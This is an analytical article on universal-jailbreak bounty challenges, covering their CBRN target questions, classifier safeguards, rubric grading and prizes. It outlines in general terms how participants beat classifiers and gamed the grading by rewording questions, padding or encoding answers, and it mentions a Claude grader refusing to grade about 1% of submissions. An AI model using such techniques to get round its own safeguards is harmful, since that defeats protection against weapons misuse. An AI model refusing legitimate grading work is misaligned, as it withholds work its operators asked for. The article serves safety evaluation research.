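# Universal-jailbreak bounty challenges as tests of known threats

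## What the challenges ask and why developers run them

A universal-jailbreak bounty is a contest in which an AI developer pays outsiders to look for one method that makes a guarded model answer a fixed list of forbidden questions. The questions concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its first such bounty in summer 2024, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opened one in July 2025. Top prizes have ranged from $15,000 to $50,000.

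### Jailbreaks and the safeguards around a model

Developers train their chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training alone is fairly easy to get around. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post for general readers, reports an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective attacks then known. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected only by refusal training, blocked 14% of the prompts.

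So developers put more layers around the model. "Safeguards" means everything that stands between a user and harmful output, including refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring. OpenAI combines trained refusals, safety classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Anthropic runs some classifiers in real time and more powerful ones offline, to spot jailbreaks and attempts at them, and it counts its bounty as a safeguard too. It also vets some users by hand and gives them models whose output these classifiers do not restrict. People usually compare such an arrangement to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where harm gets through only if the holes line up.

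One layer of safeguards can fail even when the complete system blocks harmful requests. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found an example when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the system-level classifiers switched off rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them even without the classifiers. Bounty participants normally attack only the complete system, so they would probably never have noticed the weakness.

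Anthropic's bounties mainly test one layer of defense, its Constitutional Classifiers. A classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes their training. The team writes a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what content is permitted or forbidden. The rules might permit recipes for mustard, for example, but forbid recipes for mustard gas. A language model without harmlessness training then generates example questions and answers of both kinds, which are translated, paraphrased and recast in the style of known jailbreaks. The team fine-tunes two classifiers on these examples, plus a pool of harmless material that keeps false alarms down. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier scores the answer token by token as it appears (a token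 is a word or a piece of one), so it can cut the answer off midway. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced this pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt that led to it. They later added a first check that uses little compute, so that only suspicious exchanges reach the more compute-intensive classifier.

A classifier that blocked everything would pass any bounty challenge, so developers also have to track how often a classifier refuses ordinary requests and how much computation it adds. Sharma and colleagues found that the improved 2025 version raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

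### Red teaming, bounties and what developers want from them

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A bug bounty opens that work to outsiders and pays them for results. In ordinary software security, researchers report whatever flaws they find, and the company pays according to how serious each one is. OpenAI runs a bounty like this for its own products. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT earns a base bounty of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses.

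A universal-jailbreak bounty uses the payment scheme of a software bug bounty, but the developer decides in advance which answers count as harmful, and participants compete to extract them. Anthropic directs reports of ordinary software flaws to a separate channel.

Anthropic's reasons for running these challenges have shifted over time. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, published in summer 2024, invited outsiders to attack a safeguard system that Anthropic had not yet released, so that the company could find the holes first. By May 2025 the company had added a more formal purpose. Anthropic (2025) presented its new bounty as a stress test of the protections that its own safety framework would require for more capable models. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes the standing programme, lists four aims: finding universal jailbreaks in deployed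 systems, continuing to assess the safeguards, testing whether the company's monitoring detects an attack, and giving people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already circulating.

These aims differ somewhat in which results matter. A developer looking for weaknesses to fix values every partial success, while one who needs evidence that a model is safe to deploy cares mostly about whether anyone succeeds completely.

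### Why one method for every question

The word "universal" reflects the kind of misuse Sharma and colleagues have in mind, in which a person without expert training uses a model to carry out a long scientific process they could not manage alone. They worry about uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using the model. For uplift to be significant, they argue, the model must reliably give accurate information to the non-expert, who usually cannot check a scientific claim. It must also help with the vast majority of the separate questions that come up along the way, and its answers must be detailed, correct and specific, because general knowledge is not enough to complete a technical procedure.

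A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to give detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain. In effect, it turns the guarded model into an unguarded one.

A jailbreak is much more useful for a process with many steps if it works reliably at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that a process has ten steps, each step needs one correct answer, and the answers succeed or fail independently. A jailbreak that works 90% of the time would get a person through all ten steps about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). One that works half the time would do so about once in a thousand attempts. The odds are better in real processes, because people can ask again and some mistakes show up in practice. But a non-expert would have difficulty telling which answer was wrong.

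That problem is real, because jailbreaks can make a model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two jailbreak methods on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 74.2% without a jailbreak, 49% under one method and 32.3% under the other. But the researchers took the gap between the two methods as a sign that attackers could find new ones that reduce performance less.

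Ten narrow jailbreaks, each good for one question, could in principle take someone as far as one universal jailbreak, but they are harder to obtain. The attacker has to search for each one, and every failed attempt is another chance for account monitoring to detect them. Anthropic points out that in real use it could watch for and investigate people who repeatedly trigger the classifiers. A skilled attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once and can then pass it to someone who could never have found it.

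Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered more for a universal jailbreak than for other ways of succeeding. For its public demo in February 2025, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get all the questions answered by any means and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's first two bounties offered $25,000 for one prompt that worked on everything and $10,000 for a set of prompts that together did the same.

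A trained chemist who is stuck at a single step needs only one good answer, so a narrow jailbreak would be enough. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because they regard uplift to non-experts as the greatest concern. The bounties are based on that judgement, so anyone who thinks experts are the bigger worry should expect less from the bounties.

### The rules so far

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the classifiers in a private programme run through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other firms. The February 2025 demo was open to anyone, and Anthropic added prize money on the third day. After that the company went back to private programmes. Its May 2025 announcement did not give the number of questions participants would face, but Cunningham and colleagues report eight for campaigns on the same two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet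 and Claude Opus 4, with top payouts between $25,000 and $35,000. Anthropic later replaced four of the eight questions.

OpenAI has always restricted entry to people on a vetted list and applicants it approves. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered the version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user, asked for one prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions from a new, empty chat. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the condition that the attempt must not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept that condition, cut the list to five questions and limited testing to Codex Desktop, its desktop coding application. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the series into a standing private programme and doubled the top reward.

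| Programme | Dates | Model | Questions | Top prize | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype classifiers | Applications to 16 August 2024; two months of testing | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) | 10, CBRN | $15,000 | Invited researchers |
| Anthropic, public demo | 3 to 10 February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8, chemical weapons | $20,000 | Anyone |
| Anthropic, private programme | To 18 May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8, CBRN | $25,000 | Earlier participants and approved applicants |
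| Anthropic, successor programme | From 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8, CBRN | $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign | Earlier participants and approved applicants |
| Anthropic, standing programme | Ongoing (rules of 16 March 2026) | The latest, most advanced Claude model | Biological; number not public | $35,000 | Approved applicants |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Testing from 29 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10, biological and chemical | $25,000 | Vetted invitees and approved applicants |
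| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Testing from 16 September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10, biological and chemical | $25,000 | Vetted invitees and approved applicants |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Applications 23 April to 22 June 2026; testing to 27 July 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | 5, biological | $25,000, raised to $50,000 on 9 July | Vetted invitees and approved applicants |
| OpenAI, standing programme | From 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (the only model in scope after 27 July) | Biological; number not public | $50,000 | Approved applicants, including those from the GPT-5.5 round |

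OpenAI and Anthropic define "universal" slightly differently. OpenAI requires a single prompt for all the questions, while Anthropic accepts a strategy whose wording can be adapted somewhat from one question to the next. OpenAI's version is harder to satisfy, and the rule against triggering moderation makes it harder still, since a participant who gets every answer can fail for triggering it. A failure to win under OpenAI's rules is therefore weaker evidence about determined attackers, who can use a different prompt for every question.

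The current scope of OpenAI's standing programme is uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (*Safety overview*, 2026), but eight weeks later, on 29 October, its public notice (OpenAI, 2026) still named only GPT-5.6. The company then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI had promised to tell the programme's researchers about changes of scope, but they sign non-disclosure agreements. The newer models may well be in the programme by now, but outsiders cannot check, so citing the bounty as a test of either Astra model would require confirmation from the company.

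### Confirmation and discovery

A confirmation test checks whether a safeguard holds against a threat that someone specified beforehand. A discovery tool is a procedure that can bring up a kind of harm nobody had specified. (Software testers also use "confirmation testing" for rerunning a test after a fix, to see whether the fault has gone. OpenAI does this with reported jailbreaks, which it reproduces, mitigates and tests again.)

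The bounties in the table are confirmation tests. The developer picks the domain, writes the questions and decides what a harmful answer would contain before participants start. The organisers' descriptions fit this reading. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* states that the goal of the February 2025 demo was to "test and validate" the classifiers, and OpenAI calls the target of its standing programme a "predefined biosafety challenge".

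The method of attack, however, is unrestricted. In the prototype programme participants could use any jailbreaking technique, and developers pay outsiders because some of them will try what the staff did not think of. A bounty can therefore turn up an unknown route to a known harm. It can also expose a fault outside the classifiers. One report in the prototype programme led Sharma and colleagues to an error in the deployment code, which let a short stretch of text through after the output classifier had flagged it. Nobody had foreseen that route, but the information it led to was on the list from the start.

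An unknown harm is a dangerous use of the model that nobody has thought to forbid. It is easy to confuse with a known harm that a particular challenge leaves out. Anthropic named both cybersecurity and CBRN as high-risk domains in its 2024 announcement, but all ten questions in the prototype programme were about CBRN. The February 2025 demo covered only chemical weapons, so a method that worked only on biological questions would have won nothing. These omissions result from budget and priorities, and a developer can fix them by writing more questions.

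Nobody can write a question about an unknown harm. A participant might still discover such a harm while working through the list, but it would earn no points towards the prize because the graders would have nothing to score it against. The participant would have to report it another way, such as through the general safety reports that Anthropic invited by email alongside its first bounty.

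## Writing the target questions and grading the answers

What a bounty can show depends on its target questions and on how graders score the answers. The developer has to choose a harm, write questions about it that are safe to hand out, decide how many a single jailbreak must get the model to answer, and define what counts as an answer. Anthropic has published most of its choices, including the prompts it gave its grading models. OpenAI has published its conditions for winning but no grading standard, so almost all the public evidence on grading comes from Anthropic.

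### Choosing the harm and writing the questions

A domain like "biological weapons" is too broad to test as a whole, so the developer has to pick specific tasks within it. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that match a realistic threat, which a malicious person would need answered to gain any uplift. They drew this lesson from the prototype programme, where participants got some questions answered far more often than others. A question that any textbook answers adds little, because the answer isn't something the safeguards were supposed to protect.

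The questions also have to be safe to distribute. Anthropic invited hundreds of people to the prototype programme, so it chose ten questions that would not in themselves help anyone cause harm. This requirement limits how realistic the questions can be. A precise question about one obstacle in a process reveals that the obstacle exists, and a list of such questions could outline the process. Vaguer questions reveal less, but a model can answer them with general knowledge, which makes it hard to tell whether a safeguard has failed.

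Keeping the questions secret helps somewhat, because secret questions can be more specific. Anthropic now shares its biological questions only with accepted participants, who are not allowed to disclose them, and OpenAI puts all prompts and completions under a non-disclosure agreement. But outsiders then cannot judge whether the questions were realistic, or even clear.

If the unguarded model cannot answer a question, no jailbreak can extract the answer, and the developer learns nothing about the safeguards when participants fail. So it makes sense to try every question on the unguarded model first. Narrow questions are easier to grade. Sharma and colleagues note that an unguarded model's answers cover more topics when a question is open-ended or the model is unsure, which makes it harder to define a full answer.

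### How each company defines "universal"

Anthropic's published definitions differ on how much of a domain a universal jailbreak has to cover. Sharma and colleagues require it to work on the "vast majority" of questions in the domain. Under Anthropic's May 2025 announcement, a vulnerability only has to work "across many topics". In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues credit their definition to the earlier paper but write "a majority of target queries", which could mean five out of eight. Anthropic's standing rules describe a technique that works "regardless of the input prompt", which would allow no exceptions if taken literally.

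In practice, the scoring rules determine whether a jailbreak counts as universal. For the prototype programme, Anthropic required detailed answers to all ten questions. A method that worked on nine would plausibly have met the written definition but failed the test.

The number of questions an attack must answer to count as a universal jailbreak can change the headline result. Cunningham and colleagues report mainly on high-risk vulnerabilities, attacks that answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half as much detail as the unguarded model. Participants found 13 of these in Anthropic's older classifier system, but only four answered all eight questions. The count of universal jailbreaks would therefore be 13 if a majority of answers is enough and four if all eight are required.

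OpenAI kept its one-prompt definition for its GPT-5.5 programme. The requirement of a clean chat appears to exclude methods that work up to a harmful request over a long conversation, which some participants in Anthropic's prototype programme tried. The rule against triggering moderation is less clear, because OpenAI's public notice does not specify whether participants may trigger it while searching for the prompt, as long as the final run is clean. If they may not, the challenge is much harder, since most searches involve many failures.

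I would not expect the two definitions to pick out the same attacks, and each fits a different part of the threat.

Anyone can paste a single fixed prompt, but a strategy that needs new wording for each question requires some skill to use. A developer worried about non-experts should therefore specify how much adaptation the rules allow, and ideally have someone other than the inventor do the adapting. Anthropic had to judge how much adaptation to allow after its public demo, when it classed one method as borderline partly because some questions had needed more than trivial changes. HackerOne, which ran the demo with Anthropic, had described a universal jailbreak as working "with a single input", which is closer to OpenAI's rule.

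### How many questions to ask

A short list of target questions takes less work to write and grade, but clearing it proves less. A method's coverage is the share of questions in a domain on which it works. If the developer draws the target questions at random from the whole domain, and the attacker settles on a method before seeing them, a method with coverage *p* clears all *n* questions with probability *p* to the power *n*. With 80% coverage, that probability is 0.11 for ten questions, 0.17 for eight and 0.33 for five.

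The same formula gives a lower bound on coverage after a win. Setting *p* to the power *n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives 0.74 for ten questions, 0.69 for eight and 0.55 for five. Any method with lower coverage would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding on every question. So success on five out of five random questions would be good evidence that the method works on a bit more than half the domain, which is well short of "the vast majority".

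| Coverage of the method | Clears all 5 | Clears all 8 | Clears all 10 | Clears at least 6 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 95% lower bound on coverage after just reaching the mark | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

OpenAI's cut from ten questions to five therefore makes a win weaker evidence than before. It also makes a failure to win stronger evidence, other things being equal, because a good method had a better chance of succeeding.

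Anthropic's threshold for a high-risk vulnerability, at least six of eight, is much better than requiring all eight for detecting strong but imperfect methods. A method with 80% coverage would meet it four times out of five, but would get all eight only about one time in six. A method with 50% coverage would also meet the threshold about one time in seven. That seems like a good tradeoff for a developer looking for holes to fix, but six out of eight is weak evidence that a jailbreak is universal.

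Longer lists help only up to a point if no misses are allowed. To show 90% coverage at the same level of confidence, a method would have to succeed on all 29 random questions, and a method with exactly 90% coverage would do so less than 5% of the time. A developer wanting that much precision would do better to use a long list and allow some misses.

### Why the bounds fail when attackers know the questions

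Bounty participants can see the questions while they work, so they can try a method, find out which questions it fails on and revise it until it succeeds. A method tuned this way can succeed on all eight questions even if it would fail on most others in the domain, so 0.69 is no longer a valid lower bound on its success rate across the domain.

Feedback from the graders makes the tuning easier. For most of the prototype programme, Sharma and colleagues let participants resubmit each report once, after telling them which answers had passed but not the scores. In the public demo, an automatic grader judged answers as participants went along, and they could run it again. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would get no such feedback and could check a set of instructions only by trying to follow them.

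Even without tuning, a method that isn't universal can clear the whole list by luck if participants try enough methods. Suppose they try 100 unrelated methods, each with 60% coverage, on randomly chosen questions. The chance that at least one clears the list is about 45% with ten questions, 82% with eight and over 99% with five. A hundred is realistic, since the prototype programme alone drew 113 reports. Real methods overlap, so these probabilities are too high, but a contest's winner is still the best of many attempts and probably benefited from luck.

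The developer picks the target questions because they seem dangerous, so they are not a random sample. Its classifiers may be unusually strict or well trained on those topics, and it is hard to know in which direction this selection biases the result.

One remedy is for the developer to hold some questions back from participants and test each submitted method on them. This is easy under OpenAI's definition, because the prompt stays fixed and only the question changes. Under Anthropic's definition, someone has to adapt the wording, preferably following instructions that the participant wrote beforehand. If the developer tests one method on eight randomly chosen held-out questions and the method succeeds on all of them, the bound of 0.69 holds again. Neither company's public rules mention this step.

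A winning jailbreak that was tuned to the target questions is still bad news for the developer, because a real attacker would also have particular questions and tune a method to them. If the target questions are the ones that matter most, even a method that works only on those is dangerous. But the developer cannot infer from the win how well the method would work on other questions in the domain.

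### Unequal questions and replacements

The arithmetic also treats all questions as equally hard, but their difficulty varied in Anthropic's prototype programme. Sharma and colleagues excluded 28 reports that were invalid, off-topic or superseded, and analysed the remaining 85. Four of the 85 got a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 got one to the easiest.

With a spread like that, one or two questions can largely decide whether anyone wins. Suppose a method has an 85% chance on each of nine questions and a 35% chance on the tenth. Its average is still 80%, but its chance of clearing all ten falls from 11% to 8%, and most of its failures involve the tenth question. This is a problem if that question is hard because its rubric is too strict about minor details, rather than because the safeguards are strongest there, since a failure to win then partly reflects the grading.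 The counts for each question don't show which explanation is right, so a developer would have to look at the failed answers or check how reliably the unguarded model passes its own rubric.

Totals are hard to interpret for the same reason. Two reports that each answer seven of ten questions may differ greatly in value if only one answers the hardest question, so results for each question are worth recording. The demo's figures are less useful here because its eight questions were successive levels. Anthropic reports that 339 participants passed the first and four passed the last, but the drop reflects how many people gave up along the way as well as how hard the later questions were.

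Cunningham and colleagues later replaced four of Anthropic's eight questions with newer ones, starting with the test of their two-stage classifier system. They give no specific reason for the swap, but list it among several changes meant to make red teaming more efficient. They gave participants the old questions and rubrics to practise on, and found that sample questions and rubrics improved the quality of submissions.

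There are good reasons to replace questions anyway. Anthropic invited earlier participants back to its later programmes, and people who have worked on the same questions for months may have methods that work on little else. New questions also test whether the developer's improvements carry over to other questions, since a team that keeps fixing the attacks it sees can end up defending one list especially well. It is unclear whether Anthropic had either problem in mind.

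But new questions make it harder to compare one system with another. Cunningham and colleagues found 0.00885 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries for their single exchange classifier and 0.00878 for the two-stage system, and they treat the rates as matching. The questions and the reward structure changed between the tests, and the rates are based on two and five vulnerabilities respectively, so they are weak evidence that the two systems are about equally robust. Keeping half of the old questions allows a comparison on that half, if the developer reports its results separately.

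### Scoring an answer against the unguarded model

A jailbroken model may reply at length without giving away anything useful, so graders need a standard for what counts as an answer. Anthropic takes the standard from the unguarded model. In the procedure that Sharma and colleagues describe, language models do most of the work:

1. The developer puts the target question to the unguarded model five times.
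2. A language model breaks each answer down into topics and lists key terms for each one. A typical answer contains between 8 and 18 topics.
3. A language model merges the five lists into one rubric, which keeps the topics that most of the answers share.
4. The developer scores the unguarded answers against this rubric and takes the average.
5. A grading model gives the participant's answer one point for every rubric topic it covers. A single matching term, or a close equivalent, is enough for the point.
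6. The answer passes if it has at least half the average unguarded score, rounded up.

One published example has a rubric with 12 topics. The unguarded model averaged 9.2 points on it, and half of that is 4.6, so a participant needed 5 points to pass.

Under the instructions for writing rubrics, words from the question itself do not count, because otherwise a participant could score by having the model repeat the question. General knowledge, safety advice and words common in refusals mostly do not count either. Because participants might get answers in code or in another language, Anthropic asked them to submit decoded versions as well. Participants also had to supply message identifiers, and when a report reached the pass mark on at least two questions, Anthropic retrieved the original exchanges and graded them again.

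This method makes it possible to grade many submissions without a specialist reading each one. However, the score measures how closely an answer resembles what the unguarded model would have written, which may be wrong. If the model makes the same mistake in most of its five answers, the mistake can end up in the rubric and earn points, while a correct answer that takes a different approach may earn few. Anthropic's current rules mention accuracy as well as detail, but the company keeps its present rubric private.

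The pass mark also changes with the model. A more capable unguarded model will tend to write more detailed answers, so a participant may need to extract more information to reach half. An equally dangerous answer could therefore pass against last year's model and fail against this year's. Every topic counts for one point, even though a single missing detail can sometimes make a procedure useless while several others hardly matter.

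### Half the detail, or all of it

The 50% mark is fairly generous to attackers. In the prototype programme, nine reports passed more than six of the ten questions when answers needed only half the detail of the unguarded model's. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, no report passed more than five.

A low pass mark gives the developer an early warning, which helps it fix weaknesses before they become serious, but participants have little reason to continue once they reach it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were paid as soon as they had half the detail, and might have found stronger attacks with more incentive.

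Cunningham and colleagues therefore added a "strong pass" for answers with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail. Each strong pass multiplied the reward by 1.05. The 50% mark still decided whether an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability, so the stricter standard mainly affected what participants earned.

Readers have to check which grading threshold a claim uses. Cunningham and colleagues report that no jailbreak of the final, production-grade system answered all eight questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail. For the earlier two-stage system, they report only that no jailbreak answered all eight at a "similar" level of detail. This second claim is weaker because it does not rule out an attack that answered all eight at half detail, which would have counted as success on every question under the rule they applied to the other systems.

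### How participants exploited the rubric

Participants in the prototype programme often found it easier to beat the rubric than the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues found two main strategies in the most successful reports. Some participants reworded a harmful question into a harmless one on a related subject, whose answer shared many terms with the rubric. Others got the model to write so much that some of the right terms were bound to appear.

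Two submissions passed the question with the 12-topic rubric, even though Sharma and colleagues read both by hand and judged them less useful for causing harm than an unguarded answer. One participant combined the answers to four separate prompts and scored exactly the 5 points needed, although only two of the answers contained anything on the rubric. Another scored 8 points with a single prompt that did not mention the dangerous substance.

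The graders counted terms without checking whether the answer dealt with the original question, so raising the pass mark would not have solved the problem. The later "strong pass" required three quarters of the unguarded average, which is 6.9 points on that rubric, so the submission with 8 points would still have qualified.

Part of the cause was a sensible precaution. Jailbreaks often bury harmful material in irrelevant text to get it past a classifier, so the grading model had instructions to credit key terms wherever they appeared. This keeps real successes from being missed, but it also rewards padding.

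Sharma and colleagues used a further check in their automated tests but not in the bounty. After the rubric scoring, another language model reads the original question and the answer and judges whether the answer addresses the question. They found that this step reduced the number of harmless answers that the pipeline marked as harmful. The check would probably have caught some of the reworded questions. But its instructions still treat the rubric as the main guide, so an answer full of the right terms might have passed anyway.

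Another of their experiments suggests that the rewording was common. They ran a random tenth of the programme's prompts on several versions of the model. With no safeguards, the model gave a passing answer to only about 16% of them. The figure was 14% with refusal training and 0.5% with both classifiers added. If most of the prompts had been straightforward harmful requests in disguise, the model without safeguards should have given many more passing answers. Sharma and colleagues think the 16% figure is low likely because participants changed what the questions meant, though some of the prompts may also have been mere probing.

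Inflated scores favour the participants, yet nobody cleared all ten questions, which strengthens the programme's result. But any time participants spent collecting rubric points left less for breaking the classifiers, which weakens it. Sharma and colleagues observe that attackers go for the weakest component, which here seemed to be the grading. A stricter rubric might have produced fewer passing answers and better attacks.

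### When the grader refuses to grade

In the February 2025 demo, Anthropic used Claude as the automatic grader and asked it to compare each answer with one from an unguarded model. Claude has refusal training of its own, and it declined to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% of those for question 4.

Anthropic estimates that only about 1% of the refused submissions on question 4 would have passed with a grader that had no refusal training and took extra steps to decode the answers. Over the whole demo, 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome if graded a second time, and most of the affected participants did run the grader again.

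An error rate that low hardly affects the overall statistics, but a single grading error can deny a participant the prize in a contest that requires passing every question. It could also lead the developer to report that nobody had won when somebody had. Errors in the last few questions are the most serious because so few participants get that far. Anthropic fixed the grading errors during its analysis and regraded the submissions of the two participants who had passed question 7 but not question 8.

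## Recruiting attackers, paying them and disclosing results

How hard a bounty tests a model's safeguards depends on who takes part and how long they keep trying. The developer controls much of this through its entry rules and prizes. It also decides how much help to give participants and how much to disclose to the public afterwards.

### Vetted entry and open entry

Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications for Anthropic's prototype programme and invited 405 people. Applicants answered questions about their jailbreaking experience and some open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and the highest scorers received invitations. They included professors, experienced red-teaming contractors and some newcomers, and most had tried jailbreaking before.

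Only about 183 of the 405 people selected and invited became active, which the team defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. A developer that reports only the number of people invited can therefore make a test look more than twice as big as it was.

OpenAI also vets its applicants. For its GPT-5 bounty, it asked them for a name, an affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. None of its bounty notices gives the number of people it admitted.

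Vetting lets a developer share more with participants, including specific questions and details of the safeguards, because the developer knows who they are and can hold them to confidentiality. But vetting favours people whose applications look good. A talented jailbreaker who filled in the form carelessly would have scored badly for effort in Anthropic's programme. The ethics score also screened out the people most like real attackers, which is sensible but means that a vetted group can only imitate them.

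Anthropic's public demo in February 2025 had no such filter, and 13,960 people tried it. Most gave up quickly, and only 339 (about 2.4%) got past the first question. Anthropic based its main figures on those 339 because it wanted to know how the system held up against people with some jailbreaking skill. The last two columns below show Anthropic's estimated hours divided by the number of people, and its total payout divided by the hours.

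| Group | People | Estimated hours | Hours per person | Payout per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype programme, active participants | 183 | 4,720 | 26 | $20 |
| Public demo, those who passed a question | 339 | 3,700 | 11 | $15 |
| Public demo, everyone | 13,960 | Over 10,000 | About 0.7 | Under $6 |

The vetted participants worked much longer on average, but nobody cleared all ten questions in the prototype programme. Four entrants cleared all eight in the open demo. These results don't show whether open or vetted entry brings in better attackers, because the contests differed in too many other ways. The demo had fewer questions, all on chemical weapons, and an automatic grader that gave quick feedback. The prototype's classifiers were also extremely strict, refusing about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic.

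Open entry creates a clear security risk, because anyone planning a real attack could have used the demo to practise on Anthropic's classifiers, with a grader to confirm what worked. That risk seems acceptable for a one-week research demo. It would be harder to justify for a challenge that used a deployed model and questions specific enough to match a realistic threat.

### What the prizes reward

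In the prototype programme, Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the report answered. It paid a total of $95,000, or roughly $500 per active participant. Paying by the question gives people a reason to continue when the top prize looks out of reach, and gives the developer many partial attacks to learn from. But it also makes stopping early fairly attractive, because someone with six answers can take the money rather than spend another month on the four hardest questions.

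Starting with the test of the two-stage classifier system, Cunningham and colleagues raised the maximum payment to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. This should concentrate effort on the result Anthropic cares about most, but participants bear more of the risk, and a person who finds a narrow weakness has less reason to report it.

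Anthropic ran the demo as a race with two prizes, each for the first entrant to meet its goal. It later also paid the two successful entrants who had missed out on these prizes, raising the total from the promised $30,000 to $55,000. The extra payments were generous, but entrants could not have counted on them when deciding how much time to spend on the challenge.

OpenAI's first three bounty notices also offered their main reward, $25,000, to the first true universal jailbreak. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI no longer listed the earlier $10,000 prize for answering every question with several prompts, leaving only smaller, discretionary awards for anything less than a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the main reward to $50,000 and kept partial awards discretionary. It does not limit the main reward to the first success, so OpenAI may now be willing to pay more than one winner.

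A prize like this is a poor deal for most professionals. Suppose a skilled red teamer can earn $100 an hour elsewhere and expects to need 100 hours. The person who found the only universal jailbreak of Anthropic's single exchange classifier reported that it took that long. The attempt costs the red teamer $10,000 in lost earnings, so they would need a 40% chance of winning to break even on a $25,000 prize and a 20% chance on a $50,000 one. Few people could put their chances that high, especially when racing others.

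Universal-jailbreak bounties probably attract people who could earn less elsewhere, or who have motives besides money, such as curiosity, reputation or concern about safety. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement removes much of the reputational benefit and makes the programme unattractive to academics who need to publish. The application form puts off jailbreakers who work under pseudonyms. Even the doubled reward of $50,000 is half what OpenAI offers for an exceptional flaw in its software.

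The prizes may also fail to attract biologists. OpenAI welcomes applicants with experience in chemical or biological risk, but it pays for beating the safeguards, which few of them know how to do. Teams could help by combining the two skills. OpenAI's terms allow collaborators, and a team of two found the universal jailbreak in Anthropic's demo.

There is some direct evidence that a bounty can miss strong attackers. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools. No bounty participant had got that system to answer all eight questions in detail similar to the unguarded model's. It is unclear whether a larger prize would have attracted those experts, or whether they had tools and access that participants lacked.

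Developers therefore also hire specialists. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming organisations tested that model's safeguards for more than a month before launch. OpenAI values such long-standing partners because they build up knowledge of its safeguards from one model to the next. A bounty seems more useful for reaching people the company would not have thought to hire.

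Free access to a model also attracts people who have no interest in red teaming. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude such people. They also replaced general credits with access to one specific version of the model, partly to prevent misuse.

### Estimating how hard people tried

Developers often report the hours that participants spent, but they have to estimate them. Sharma and colleagues started from usage logs, divided time into equal blocks, and counted a participant as working for a whole block if they sent at least one query in it. The estimate depends heavily on the block length. Someone who sends one query an hour gets credit for the full hour with one-hour blocks, but only for five minutes with five-minute blocks.

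To choose the block length, the team surveyed participants partway through the programme and got 69 usable responses. They paid $50 for each response and told participants that the payment did not depend on the hours they reported. They picked the block length that brought the total hours estimated from the logs closest to the total from the survey. Applying that length to all participants gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's headline claim corresponds to the bottom of that interval.

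Any bias in the survey also biases the estimate. If respondents overstated their time by 25%, the fitted blocks would be too long and the final estimate would be about 25% too high. The confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it reflects how much the estimate varies between sets of respondents, and all of them might exaggerate. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may have inflated the figure. People tend to forget the breaks they took, and some may have wanted to look diligent to the company paying them.

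Automated queries could also inflate the estimate, since a script left running overnight would look like a person working. The team tested this by removing queries sent at more than 1.5 times the fastest manual rate. The mean changed by less than 150 hours, so scripts were probably a minor issue in the prototype programme.

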